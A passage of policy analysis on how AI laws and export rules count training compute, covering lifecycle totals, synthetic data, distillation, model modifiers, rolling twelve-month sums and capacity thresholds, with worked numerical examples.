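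SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by the compute used over the model's life. The total of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This rule is in the statute itself, whereas the EU relies on a recital and non-binding guidelines. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's phrase "prior to deployment", so training after release plainly seems to count.

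California's definition also doesn't mention synthetic data, evaluations or failed experiments, and it doesn't explain which modifications are "material". A developer could reasonably leave out evaluations and research experiments, since they are neither training runs nor modifications of the model. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate training data counts. The EU counts it when the data is private, but under California's law a developer could argue that producing data is a step before training and adds nothing to the total.

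Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress need the same two checks: whether the text uses a compute figure and, if so, whether its definition mentions later training. The federal texts are only proposals, and one added sentence could change how they count compute.

Models that pass from one company to another also raise a question under SB 53. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^24. Training the finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the second company used only a hundredth of that amount. On the more natural reading, the second company is not a frontier developer, although the model it releases may be as capable as the original.

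## Compute spent on other models: synthetic data, distillation and reused weights

A developer can gain abilities from another model by buying text that a different company's model generated, training on a stronger model's answers, or starting from parameters that someone else published. A lifecycle count needs a rule for how much of the other model's compute to include.

The choice of what to count can decide whether a model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D. Of those tokens, 4 trillion are synthetic. They are the best tenth of 40 trillion tokens generated by another model of the same size, which took 2×10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 40 trillion took 2 × 10^11 × 4×10^13,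 or 8×10^24 FLOP. The developer's total is 6×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, if it counts only its own training. The total rises to 1.4×10^25 if it adds the generation, and to 3.4×10^25 if it also adds the training of the model that generated the tokens.

### What the European Commission includes

The European Commission would put the total at 1.4×10^25 FLOP. Under its approach, a developer that trains on synthetic data the public can't access should count the compute used to generate that data, including discarded samples. In the Commission's illustration, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10. If the developer in the example above counted only the tokens it kept, generating the data would come to 8×10^23 FLOP and the total to 6.8×10^24, below the threshold.

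Counting discarded samples makes sense, since selection is part of what makes synthetic data good. When they are counted, generating the data can easily take more compute than training on it. If the generating model and the trained model are the same size, generation takes more compute once the developer keeps less than a third of the tokens.

The exclusion for failed data-generation experiments leaves a gap. A developer that keeps 1% of a large batch has to count the compute for the whole batch, but one that keeps nothing can call the batch a failed experiment and leave it out. A developer working in many small batches would have some freedom to choose which ones to call failed.

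Developers may also leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason is realistic for text collected from the web, where nobody can tell which pages a model wrote, but less convincing when the developer generated the data itself. Read literally, the rule would let the developer in the example publish its 4 trillion tokens, exclude 8×10^24 FLOP from its total and fall back under the threshold. Publishing the data would also give its rivals a valuable dataset, which is probably enough to discourage this.

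In distillation, the Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that trained the stronger "parent" model, but it does require them to count the compute the parent used to produce private answers. If a developer merges or averages sets of parameters, or starts training from existing ones, the compute that trained those parameters does count.

Suppose the parent model took 2×10^25 FLOP to train. A developer that copies its parameters and trains them further with 10^24 has a total of 2.1×10^25. Another developer trains a smaller model on the parent's answers, using 10^24 to produce the answers and 5×10^24 for training, so its total is 6×10^24. The smaller model may have gained much of the parent's ability, at least on the tasks the answers covered. The Commission doesn't explain why it counts the two cases differently. One possible reason is that a single parent's answers can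 be used to train dozens of models, and adding the parent's full training compute to each of them would exaggerate what each one received.

### Counting only what depends on the model

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues would count any computation that either directly updated the final model's parameters or created training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

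This test excludes most synthetic data generation, because text that one model wrote can train any number of others. Erben and colleagues compare such text to a dataset that people wrote, and add that an auditor would struggle to find the synthetic parts of a dataset or guess which model produced them. The hypothetical developer's total is then 6×10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 poses a legal problem, because it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

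AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used far more compute to generate its training data than to learn from it. Searching through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP. A developer that counted only the parameter updates would report about 0.2% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues count both the search that produced AlphaGo Zero's games and the training updates. They argue that the board positions reflected the system's own play at the time and would be much less useful for training a different system. That may be overstated, since good games can help train any Go program, and earlier programs had learned from human experts' games. A better reason to count the search is that the system couldn't have learned without it, as each round of play depended on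 the updates from the round before. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning in language models, which train on their own attempts.

Their other main case is Tülu 405B, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After some fine-tuning, the institute used a method called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones:

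1. The fine-tuned model and a pool of other models answer a set of prompts.
2. Another capable model scores the answers, and the developer pairs useful answers with less useful ones.
3. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model calculates how likely it would have been to give each answer.
4. The model in training makes the same calculation, and training adjusts its parameters towards the better answer in each pair, with the frozen copy's figures as a baseline.

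Erben and colleagues count only steps 3 and 4. Step 4 updates the model, and the figures from step 3 can't be used to train any other model, whereas another developer could reuse the answers and scores. The frozen copy uses two operations per parameter per token and the training uses six, so the compute is 8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens, or about 5×10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 1/80,000 of the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

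The test is less clear than it looks. Some of the answers in step 1 came from the model itself and so depended on its state, yet Erben and colleagues class them as reusable. For Tülu the difference is negligible, but a developer could have its model write millions of long solutions to hard problems, save them and train on them later. Counting the compute used to write those solutions could then change the total a great deal. Erben and colleagues also count the compute used by a distillation parent that supplies probabilities for each next word, but not by one that only writes text, although a developer could save and reuse the probabilities too.

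To limit the burden, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Tülu's preference training used far less than that share but raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that such low-compute techniques can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for serious risks. The allowance could also decide whether a model passes the threshold. If a model took 1.2×10^25 FLOP and its developer left out 19%, the reported total would be 9.7×10^24.

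Erben and colleagues also differ from the Commission on some kinds of reused parameters. Suppose a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule requires adding their compute, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, 10^25 FLOP, plus any further training. They argue that the combination uses abilities the ten models already have and doesn't necessarily create new ones. They accept that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say regulators may need to switch to a sum if that happens.

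### An American rule that went further back

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The rule required a license to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, under a new classification called ECCN 4E091. For a model trained on synthetic data, the count included the operations used to train the model that generated the data.

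Under the rule, a developer had to add the operations used to write unpublished data if a single model had written it and training on it made up more than 10% of the new model's training operations. If the writing model's parameters were also unpublished, the developer had to add the compute used to train that model too. The hypothetical developer's total would be 3.4×10^25 operations, assuming that discarded tokens count, which the rule didn't specify. If several closed models had written data used for more than 10% of the training operations, the developer would have added the training compute of only the one that took the most to train.

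The American rule took nearly the opposite approach to distillation from the EU's. A small model that learned mainly from the private outputs of a closed model above 10^26 would itself have counted as above 10^26 from the start. That suits an export control meant to keep the most advanced closed models out of certain countries, because a good distilled copy could undermine the control.

Because of the 10% cutoff, a small increase in synthetic data could add a closed model's entire training compute to the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6×10^25 operations, partly on data from a closed model that took 5×10^25. If that data accounts for 9% of the training and none of the rest is synthetic, the total stays at 6×10^25. At 11%, it rises above 1.1×10^26 and the model needs an export license. Using ten unrelated closed models at 9% each wouldn't have avoided the rule, because their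 combined share would have passed 10% and the training compute of the largest would have counted. The bureau also treated a model's checkpoints and fine-tuned versions as a single model.

No company ever had to make these calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the parts removed.

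### Counting the whole history

A recursive count would add to a model's total the compute used to train the models whose parameters the developer reused, the models that wrote some of its training data, the models behind those, and so on. This full version has only been proposed. Its appeal is that developers couldn't avoid it by distilling a model or passing it between companies, because the total would still include all the earlier compute.

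The sum has to include each computation only once. Suppose model A took 5×10^25 FLOP to train and generated training data for models B and C, which took 10^25 each. B and C then generated training data for model D, which took 2×10^25. The correct total for D is 9×10^25. Adding the full histories of B and C to D's own training would count A twice and give 1.4×10^26. The Bureau of Industry and Security used an example with the same structure to explain its ban on double counting.

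Developers would need far more records than they need for the EU's count. Someone would have to record the training compute of every model in the chain, which models it came from, which models wrote its data, and which parts of every dataset are synthetic. A developer that pays to use a closed model over the internet doesn't know how much compute trained it, and the owner may regard the figure as a trade secret. Similarly, Erben and colleagues point out that estimating compute from chips doesn't work when the chips belong to someone else.

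Web text is harder to trace, because nobody knows which models wrote which pages. A cutoff date would help. For example, a developer might have nothing further to trace if it could prove that all its data existed before September 2021 and that its parameters started as random numbers. But that model would know nothing about later events, and a developer that wanted newer text would again not know which models wrote it.

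Even with perfect records, the total would be hard to interpret. A model trained on a few thousand examples from a model that used 10^26 FLOP would have all 10^26 added to its own total. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably say how much of one model's training compute turns into better data for another. Totals would also tend to grow with each generation, so regulators would have to keep raising the threshold.

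The table gives the invented developer's total under each method.

| Method | Private data, closed writing model | Private data, published writing model | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 1.4×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 | 6×10^24 |
| Joint Research Centre study | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| US export control (rescinded) | 3.4×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 | 6×10^24 |
| Recursive count (proposal) | At least 3.4×10^25 | At least 3.4×10^25 | At least 3.4×10^25 |

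Of these, the EU's version seems the most workable for synthetic data. It counts the compute a developer spent generating its own private data, which the developer can usually measure, but not the compute other companies spent training their models. Its weak point is that a very capable distilled model can have a low total.

### When another company continues the training

Under a separate Commission rule, anyone who modifies a model becomes the legal "provider" of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The rule compares the two amounts instead of adding them. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

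The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed figure would be harder on those who modify large models. But if the original model took 10^26 FLOP, the one-third limit lets a modifier use up to 3.3×10^25 FLOP without becoming the provider. That is more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. The rescinded American control had a similar exemption for models derived from published parameters, with a limit of 2.5×10^25 operations or 25%, whichever was higher.

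Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't be expected to know and can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. This fallback can be much stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For example, if the original took 9×10^24 FLOP and had no systemic risk, a third of its compute is 3×10^24, about 90 times the fallback. A modifier in that position has good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

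When the original model has no systemic risk, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts towards the one-third limit. A modifier could therefore use a lot of compute to generate private training data without getting closer to the limit.

A modifier that passes the limit on a model without systemic risk has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission expects few modifiers to qualify for now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

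The rule works poorly when a model passes through several companies. Suppose the original took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, and four companies in turn each train it further with 6×10^24, which is 30% of that. Each stays under the limit of 6.7×10^24, so none of them counts as the provider of a modified model. Yet together they have used 2.4×10^25, more than the original developer, and the final model has taken 4.4×10^25 in total.

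The result is less certain if each company adds 30% of the compute behind the model it received. The first company then uses 6×10^24 FLOP and the second uses 7.8×10^24, which is 39% of what the first developer used. The second company passes the limit if "the original model" means the one at the start of the chain, but not if it means the one the company received. The guidelines don't specify which meaning applies. Measuring against the start of the chain would be safer, because otherwise successive companies could each add 30% and increase the total indefinitely.

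The consultation draft of April 2025 would have covered more of these cases. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025) gives the draft's limits for modifiers as roughly 3×10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3×10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. Those are a third of the draft's legal thresholds, so these figures, now a fallback, seem to have been the main test. Orrick, however, describes the draft as already using a third of the original model's compute. The draft also applied a one-third test to a developer's own later training, which could turn an update into a new model, whereas the final text applies it only to modifiers.

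According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft also made it possible for a modifier to take on systemic-risk duties when the original model had none, if the modifier knew or could be expected to know that the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines kept the one-third fraction but not this provision, and they discuss systemic-risk duties only for modifiers whose original model already posed systemic risk.

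For example, suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5×10^24, for a total of 1.15×10^25. The second company could have had systemic-risk duties under the draft, but under the final text it isn't a provider, because it used only 28% as much compute as the original training. The first company isn't responsible for the extra training, because the second didn't do it on the first's behalf. The model is over the threshold, but neither company has to notify the Commission.

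If the second company adds 4×10^24 instead, it passes the one-third limit and becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.3×10^25. The guidelines don't say whether it must then notify the Commission. There is a good argument that it must, because Article 51 refers to the cumulative compute used to train the model, and the Commission's method includes the compute behind reused parameters. A cautious company would notify the Commission, but it can only do so if it knows or can estimate how much compute the first company used, and the AI Act's open-source exemption lets some developers of ordinary models publish their parameters without preparing the technical documentation required of other developers.

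## Adding up compute over a rolling twelve months

A rolling-period count avoids the question of which model a computation belongs to, because it adds up everything one developer or cloud customer used in the past twelve months. If c₁ is the compute used today, c₂ yesterday's, and so on back to c₃₆₅, the rule applies when

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₃₆₅ > T

Like a lifecycle count, a rolling count is a sum, but it adds up the compute one company used on each day of the past year instead of the compute used at each stage of one model's life. Either count can be higher than the other. If a developer trains three unrelated models in one year with 4×10^25 FLOP each, every model stays well below 10^26, but the developer's rolling sum reaches 1.2×10^26. If another developer trains a single model for two years at 6×10^25 FLOP a year, the model's lifecycle total reaches 1.2×10^26, but the developer's rolling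 sum never exceeds 6×10^25.

To update the sum, the developer adds each new day's compute and subtracts the compute from the same day a year earlier. It doesn't have to decide where one run ends or whether two copies are the same model, but it does have to decide which computing to include. A company with a popular chatbot may use more compute answering questions than training models, so counting everything would make it look like a bigger developer than it is.

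### Calendar years, averages and lifetime totals

Several other totals sound like a rolling sum but have different values. Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 FLOP in November and December 2025, another 6×10^25 in January and February 2026, and nothing after that. The table shows each total on three later dates.

| | March 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling twelve-month sum | 1.2×10^26 | 6×10^25 | 0 |
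| Calendar-year total so far | 6×10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly average over the past twelve months | 10^25 | 5×10^24 | 0 |
| Lifetime total for the company | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 |

A calendar-year total resets to zero every January 1. This matches how companies keep their accounts, but it splits a project that runs across the new year in two, and here neither part exceeds 10^26. A rolling sum has no reset date to plan around.

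The monthly average in the table is the rolling sum divided by twelve, so using it instead of the sum doesn't change the outcome as long as the regulator also divides the threshold by twelve. Averaging over a shorter period can change the outcome, because a developer that trains heavily for two months and then stops has a much higher three-month average than twelve-month average.

A company's lifetime compute total never falls, so it eventually reflects mostly the company's age. A company that uses a steady 2×10^25 FLOP a year would pass 10^26 early in its sixth year, though its yearly use never rose.

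### When old compute drops out

A rolling sum falls when a busy period becomes more than a year old, regardless of what happens to the models trained then. This makes sense for customer checks at a cloud provider, since a customer that has rented little for a year is no longer a large customer. It works badly for duties that protect the public from a particular model. A model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP in early 2026 can do the same things in 2027, when its developer's sum may be back to zero. A rule could use the sum only to decide who becomes regulated, then keep the duties in force for as long as the developer offers the model or stores its parameters.

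Customers near the threshold cause a smaller problem. If the stricter due diligence tier starts at 10^25 FLOP and a customer's sum moves between 9.5×10^24 and 1.05×10^25 from month to month, the cloud provider has to keep starting and stopping the extra checks. One remedy is to let a customer that enters the tier at 10^25 leave only when its sum falls below a lower figure, such as 5×10^24. Another is to keep the customer in the tier until its sum has been under 10^25 for six months in a row. Under that rule, a customer that used 2×10^25 FLOP in March 2026 and nothing afterwards would leave the tier around September 2027.

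Neither remedy affects a developer that spaces out its training runs to stay below the threshold. It could use 9×10^25 FLOP every spring, and its rolling total would never reach 10^26. But it would have to wait for each run to drop out of the total before starting the next, and a year is a long time to wait in AI development.

### Two state bills with a twelve-month period

Two state bills from 2025 are the closest thing in American legislation to a rolling count of compute, though they measure compute in dollars. The original text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506) set no time period. It covered anyone who had trained at least one foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many uses) with compute costing at least $100 million, so a company that did this once would have stayed covered permanently.

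In March 2025 the bill's sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, filed a replacement text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) applied to a "large developer", which had to meet two conditions:

1. It had developed a foundation model with compute costing at least $5 million.
2. Within the "immediately preceding 12 months", it had developed one or more foundation models with compute costing at least $100 million in total.

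Didech's second amendment, in April, kept both conditions. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Lightner introduced in June, has almost the same definition. Large developers under either bill would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, report regularly on the risks of their models and hire an outside auditor every year. Fines for violations could reach $1 million.

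The second condition counts by developer instead of by model. A company with three models that each cost $40 million would be a large developer, although none of the models would have qualified under the original Illinois bill.

But the bills do not quite add up compute over a rolling year. Their twelve-month period applies to having "developed" a model, which suggests that it limits when the developer finished the model rather than when it used the compute. Suppose a developer trains one model over 18 months and spends $120 million on compute at an even rate, of which $80 million falls in the last twelve months. All $120 million would count on this reading, whereas the developer would be below $100 million if the period limited the compute. The bills would therefore add up the lifecycle totals of every model a company finished in the past year, and a company halfway through a very large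 run might not count until the run was over.

The FLOP equivalent of a dollar threshold also changes with prices. At the early-2024 prices Clark used, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 FLOP and $5 million about 7×10^24. If the price of renting chips halves, the same sums buy twice as much. Michigan's bill values compute at its price when the developer used it, so the threshold in FLOP rises as compute gets cheaper.

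Neither bill sets a minimum time for which a company remains a large developer. A company that trained a $300 million model and then finished nothing for a year would lose that status and no longer have to publish reports, even if it still sold the model. Neither definition mentions affiliated companies, so a group could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its training between two subsidiaries at $60 million each.

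Neither bill appears to have become law. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) page lists the bill's return to the Rules Committee on April 11, 2025, as the last action. In Michigan, a committee reported the bill favorably that September, and Legiplex's *Michigan House Bill HB4668* (2025) page lists another referral a week later as the last step.

Few other proposals apply a twelve-month period to compute. Avellar and Grunewald's customer checks use one only for chip purchases. Most American bills apply their thresholds to one model at a time. Illinois SB 3444, a different bill, covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million, and neither threshold is tied to a time period. A Massachusetts bill mentions "the preceding 12 months" only to adjust its dollar thresholds for inflation. No AI law in force appears to add up compute over a rolling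 year.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The Illinois and Michigan bills still identify companies by the models they train. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that regulators should decide which companies to cover by features of the company itself, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development.

Some of the risks depend more on the company than on any one model. A thief who breaks into a laboratory may take several models at once. Employees may use an unreleased model for months before it has a name or a final compute total. The same security team and managers deal with all of the company's models, so a regulator can cover many models by checking their work once. A spending figure also doesn't depend on how a developer divides its compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and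 it includes the experiments that the EU's count leaves out.

On the other hand, much of a company's spending goes to salaries, so two laboratories with the same chips and the same models could fall on opposite sides of a threshold because one pays its researchers more. A small company might also build a dangerous model cheaply by distilling a stronger one, and never come near a threshold meant for large companies. And once a regulator has picked out a company, it still has to decide which of the company's models to test, so it needs a way to measure individual models.

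Illinois combined the two approaches in SB 315, which it passed in 2026. The law uses a lifecycle count. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any material modifications of an earlier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which must have had annual gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

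So the law does have a yearly period, but it applies to revenue. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it is a weaker sign of risk than compute. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still not count as large.

### A capacity test with no period

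The US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips sets a threshold for the computing power available at one moment, not for compute used over a period. A supplier needs a license when it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies, or others the rule covers, with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the level at which the Bureau of Industry and Security treats computing power as "significant".

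Export regulations define a chip's TPP as its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s. Another export rule, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200.

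Dividing by 16 bits converts the threshold to a speed, which a year of use turns into an amount of compute:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17

7.5×10^17 × 3.15×10^7 seconds × 50% utilisation ≈ 1.2×10^25 FLOP a year

A customer with exactly this much capacity would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. With 8-bit numbers the yearly figure doubles to 2.4×10^25.

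On its face, the capacity test doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the compute, unlike a rolling sum. The rule covers a Chinese customer that rents 12,100,000 TPP for a single day, although a day at 50% utilisation yields only about 3×10^22 FLOP. It doesn't cover one that rents 11,900,000 TPP for ten years and uses more than 10^26 FLOP in that time.

The Bureau probably chose capacity partly for legal reasons. It decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule regulates cloud computing through the chips, which the Bureau does control. A supplier has to know whether it needs a license before it ships anything, when the planned data center's capacity is known but nobody has used any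 compute.

Morrison Foerster explain that a data center operator also needs a license if it starts serving these customers above the threshold after the shipment. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19 to get one. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that suppliers of recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

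A customer could still spread its use over several sites, so the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one. Two sites with 7,000,000 TPP each would exceed the threshold only if they were linked. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule adds them together, and suggests commenting on how the aggregation works. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

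The export framework that this rule rescinded did count chips over a set period, letting suppliers ship up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year to any one recipient without a license (Faegre Drinker, 2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The recipient could have taken 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January, which a rolling twelve-month limit would have prevented.

Even a rolling limit suits chip purchases badly, because chips keep working after the year ends. A buyer that took the full allowance of 1,700 H100s every year for five years would own about 8,500, but its twelve-month total would still be 1,700. A limit on chips should count all the chips the buyer still has. A rolling sum makes more sense for chip-hours, since a customer can't use last year's chip-hours again.

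### How other laws prevent splitting

Lawmakers in other fields have long written rules to stop people from splitting one large thing into several small ones. These rules differ in how long a period they cover and in what must connect the pieces.

Under the EU's Merger Regulation, companies must notify the European Commission of a merger if their turnover is high enough. When a buyer acquires part of a company, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side, so a buyer could avoid notifying the Commission by buying a company in parts. The regulation therefore treats deals between the same parties within two years as one deal, dated to the last of them. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to avoid the rules. A compute rule could similarly add together a developer's runs on the same model within two years, regardless of why it separated them. Combining only deals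 between the same parties would be a weakness in a cloud rule, because a customer could get around it by renting from two providers.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add up a person's deposits on the same business day if they know about them. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, but the same deposits on Monday and Tuesday don't. The short period keeps the sum simple for the bank but makes the rule easy to evade, so splitting transactions to avoid a report is a separate crime. A compute rule with a short period, such as a month or a quarter, would need a similar ban. With a twelve-month period the ban matters less, since a customer has to wait much longer for old use to drop out of the total.

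The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms that averaged at least 45 million monthly users in the EU over the past six months. It uses an average because adding up six monthly figures would count the same people six times. There is less reason to average compute, since each operation happens only once. The Commission ends a platform's status only after its average has stayed below 45 million for a whole year, so a service that loses users for one summer keeps its duties. A similar exit rule for compute could let a cloud customer keep its tier when it pauses between projects.

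US air pollution rules are the closest match to the problem of runs and models. A factory that expands may need a federal permit if the project would raise its emissions by more than a set amount, such as 40 tons a year of nitrogen oxides. An owner could present one expansion as several small projects. Under a policy it set out in 2009 and confirmed in 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency combines projects that are "substantially related", meaning they depend on each other technically or economically. Being close together in time isn't enough. Projects three or more years apart are presumed separate unless evidence shows otherwise.

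A regulator could apply the same test to compute by adding up only the runs that feed the same model or research program. This is more sensible than using any fixed period, but someone would have to look at each case, and companies and regulators will disagree about what counts as related. The Agency took nearly ten years to settle its own policy.

### Many small projects in one large total

The main objection to a rolling sum is that it can add up work that has nothing to do with danger. Suppose a company trains 800 models in a year, each with 2.5×10^23 FLOP, to forecast sales, read invoices and translate manuals. Its rolling sum is 2×10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold, so it would face the same duties as a company that used 2×10^26 FLOP to train a single model. But the models' abilities don't add up the way their compute does, and each can do only what 2.5×10^23 FLOP of training allows.

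This is a serious objection to using the sum alone as a trigger for heavy duties. It has less force if passing the threshold only leads to questions. A cloud provider might ask the company what it is training and how big its largest model is, and a truthful answer would end the matter. Answering would be a small burden for a company that can pay for 2×10^26 FLOP.

For heavier duties, a second condition on the largest model removes most of the problem, and the Illinois and Michigan bills already have one. At Clark's prices, the 800 models would cost about $138 million in total, which passes the $100 million condition. But each would cost about $170,000, far below the $5 million that at least one model has to reach, so the company wouldn't count as a large developer. The condition also leaves developers little room for evasion, because a company would have to keep every model below about 7×10^24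 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold.

The condition works less well for cloud providers, which would have to take the customer's word for the size of its largest model. The export rule's exemption for recommendation systems has the same problem, because a customer could say its chips were for recommending videos and then use them to train a language model.

Small projects can also be parts of a large one. The company with 800 models might instead be a laboratory running 800 experiments to find a better way to train its next big model. The rolling sum is 2×10^26 in both cases. That figure is misleading for the company that reads invoices, but for the laboratory it measures a real research effort that the EU's lifecycle count would leave out almost entirely. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to see what the experiments were for and make the kind of judgment that the Environmental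 Protection Agency makes about factories.

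## One developer's compute counted three ways

In this invented example, a developer builds one model, A, starts a second but abandons it, and runs small experiments throughout. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

The developer pre-trains A in months 1 to 3, using 2 a month. In month 4 it uses 1.5 to generate private synthetic data for A, and in month 5 it uses 2 on post-training and releases the model. It begins a second pre-training run in month 7, uses 1.5 a month on it, and abandons it at the end of month 8. In month 14 it uses 2 on a reinforcement learning update that improves A. The experiments use another 0.25 every month.

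The table counts compute over A's life under the EU guidelines, which let the developer leave out the experiments and the abandoned run. The last column includes both. Figures above the threshold are in bold.

| Month | Main activity | Used in the month | Largest run so far | Life of A so far | Past twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-training A | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Pre-training A | 2.25 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
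| 3 | Pre-training A | 2.25 | 6 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 4 | Synthetic data for A | 1.75 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | Post-training and release of A | 2.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **10.75** |
| 6 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **11** |
| 7 | Second pre-training run | 1.75 | 6 | 9.5 | **12.75** |
| 8 | Second run, then abandoned | 1.75 | 6 | 9.5 | **14.5** |
| 9 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **14.75** |
| 10 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **15** |
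| 11 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **15.25** |
| 12 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **15.5** |
| 13 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | 9.5 | **13.5** |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning update to A | 2.25 | 6 | **11.5** | **13.5** |
| 15 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | **11.5** | **11.5** |
| 16 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | **11.5** | 10 |
| 17 | Experiments only | 0.25 | 6 | **11.5** | 8 |

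### The largest run never crosses

The per-run figure reaches 6 in month 3 and stays there. By month 14 the developer has used another 5.5 on A, almost as much as in pre-training, but no single later run on A used more than 2.

This gap depends on how much later training the example assumes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. At those shares, a model with 6 of pre-training would total at most 6.7, and the lifecycle count wouldn't cross the threshold either. Pre-training is only 63% of A's total at release and 52% after the update. The release figure is plausible today, since post-training is a quarter of A's compute excluding synthetic data, compared with about a fifth for DeepSeek's R1. The figure after the update is more of a guess about where practice is heading.

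### The life of A crosses in month 14

A is on the market for nine months with a total of 9.5, just under the threshold of 10. If the developer spreads the update's compute evenly over month 14, the total passes 10 about a week into the month. The notice to the Commission could be due as early as month 12 if managers approve the update then.

Plans matter even more at the beginning. If the developer had already intended the update when it was planning A, its estimate before pre-training would have been 11.5, and it should have notified the Commission around month 1. The same model, with the same compute, would have come under the extra duties more than a year sooner. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers are usually certain of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. That works for compute the developer has already allocated, but here the threshold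 is crossed by the compute for an update that the developer may not have thought of yet. A developer also has some reason to keep its plans for updates vague.

### The rolling sum crosses first and then falls

The rolling sum passes 10 about two-thirds of the way through month 5, shortly before the developer releases A. It peaks at 15.5 in month 12, although the developer has run only small experiments for four months.

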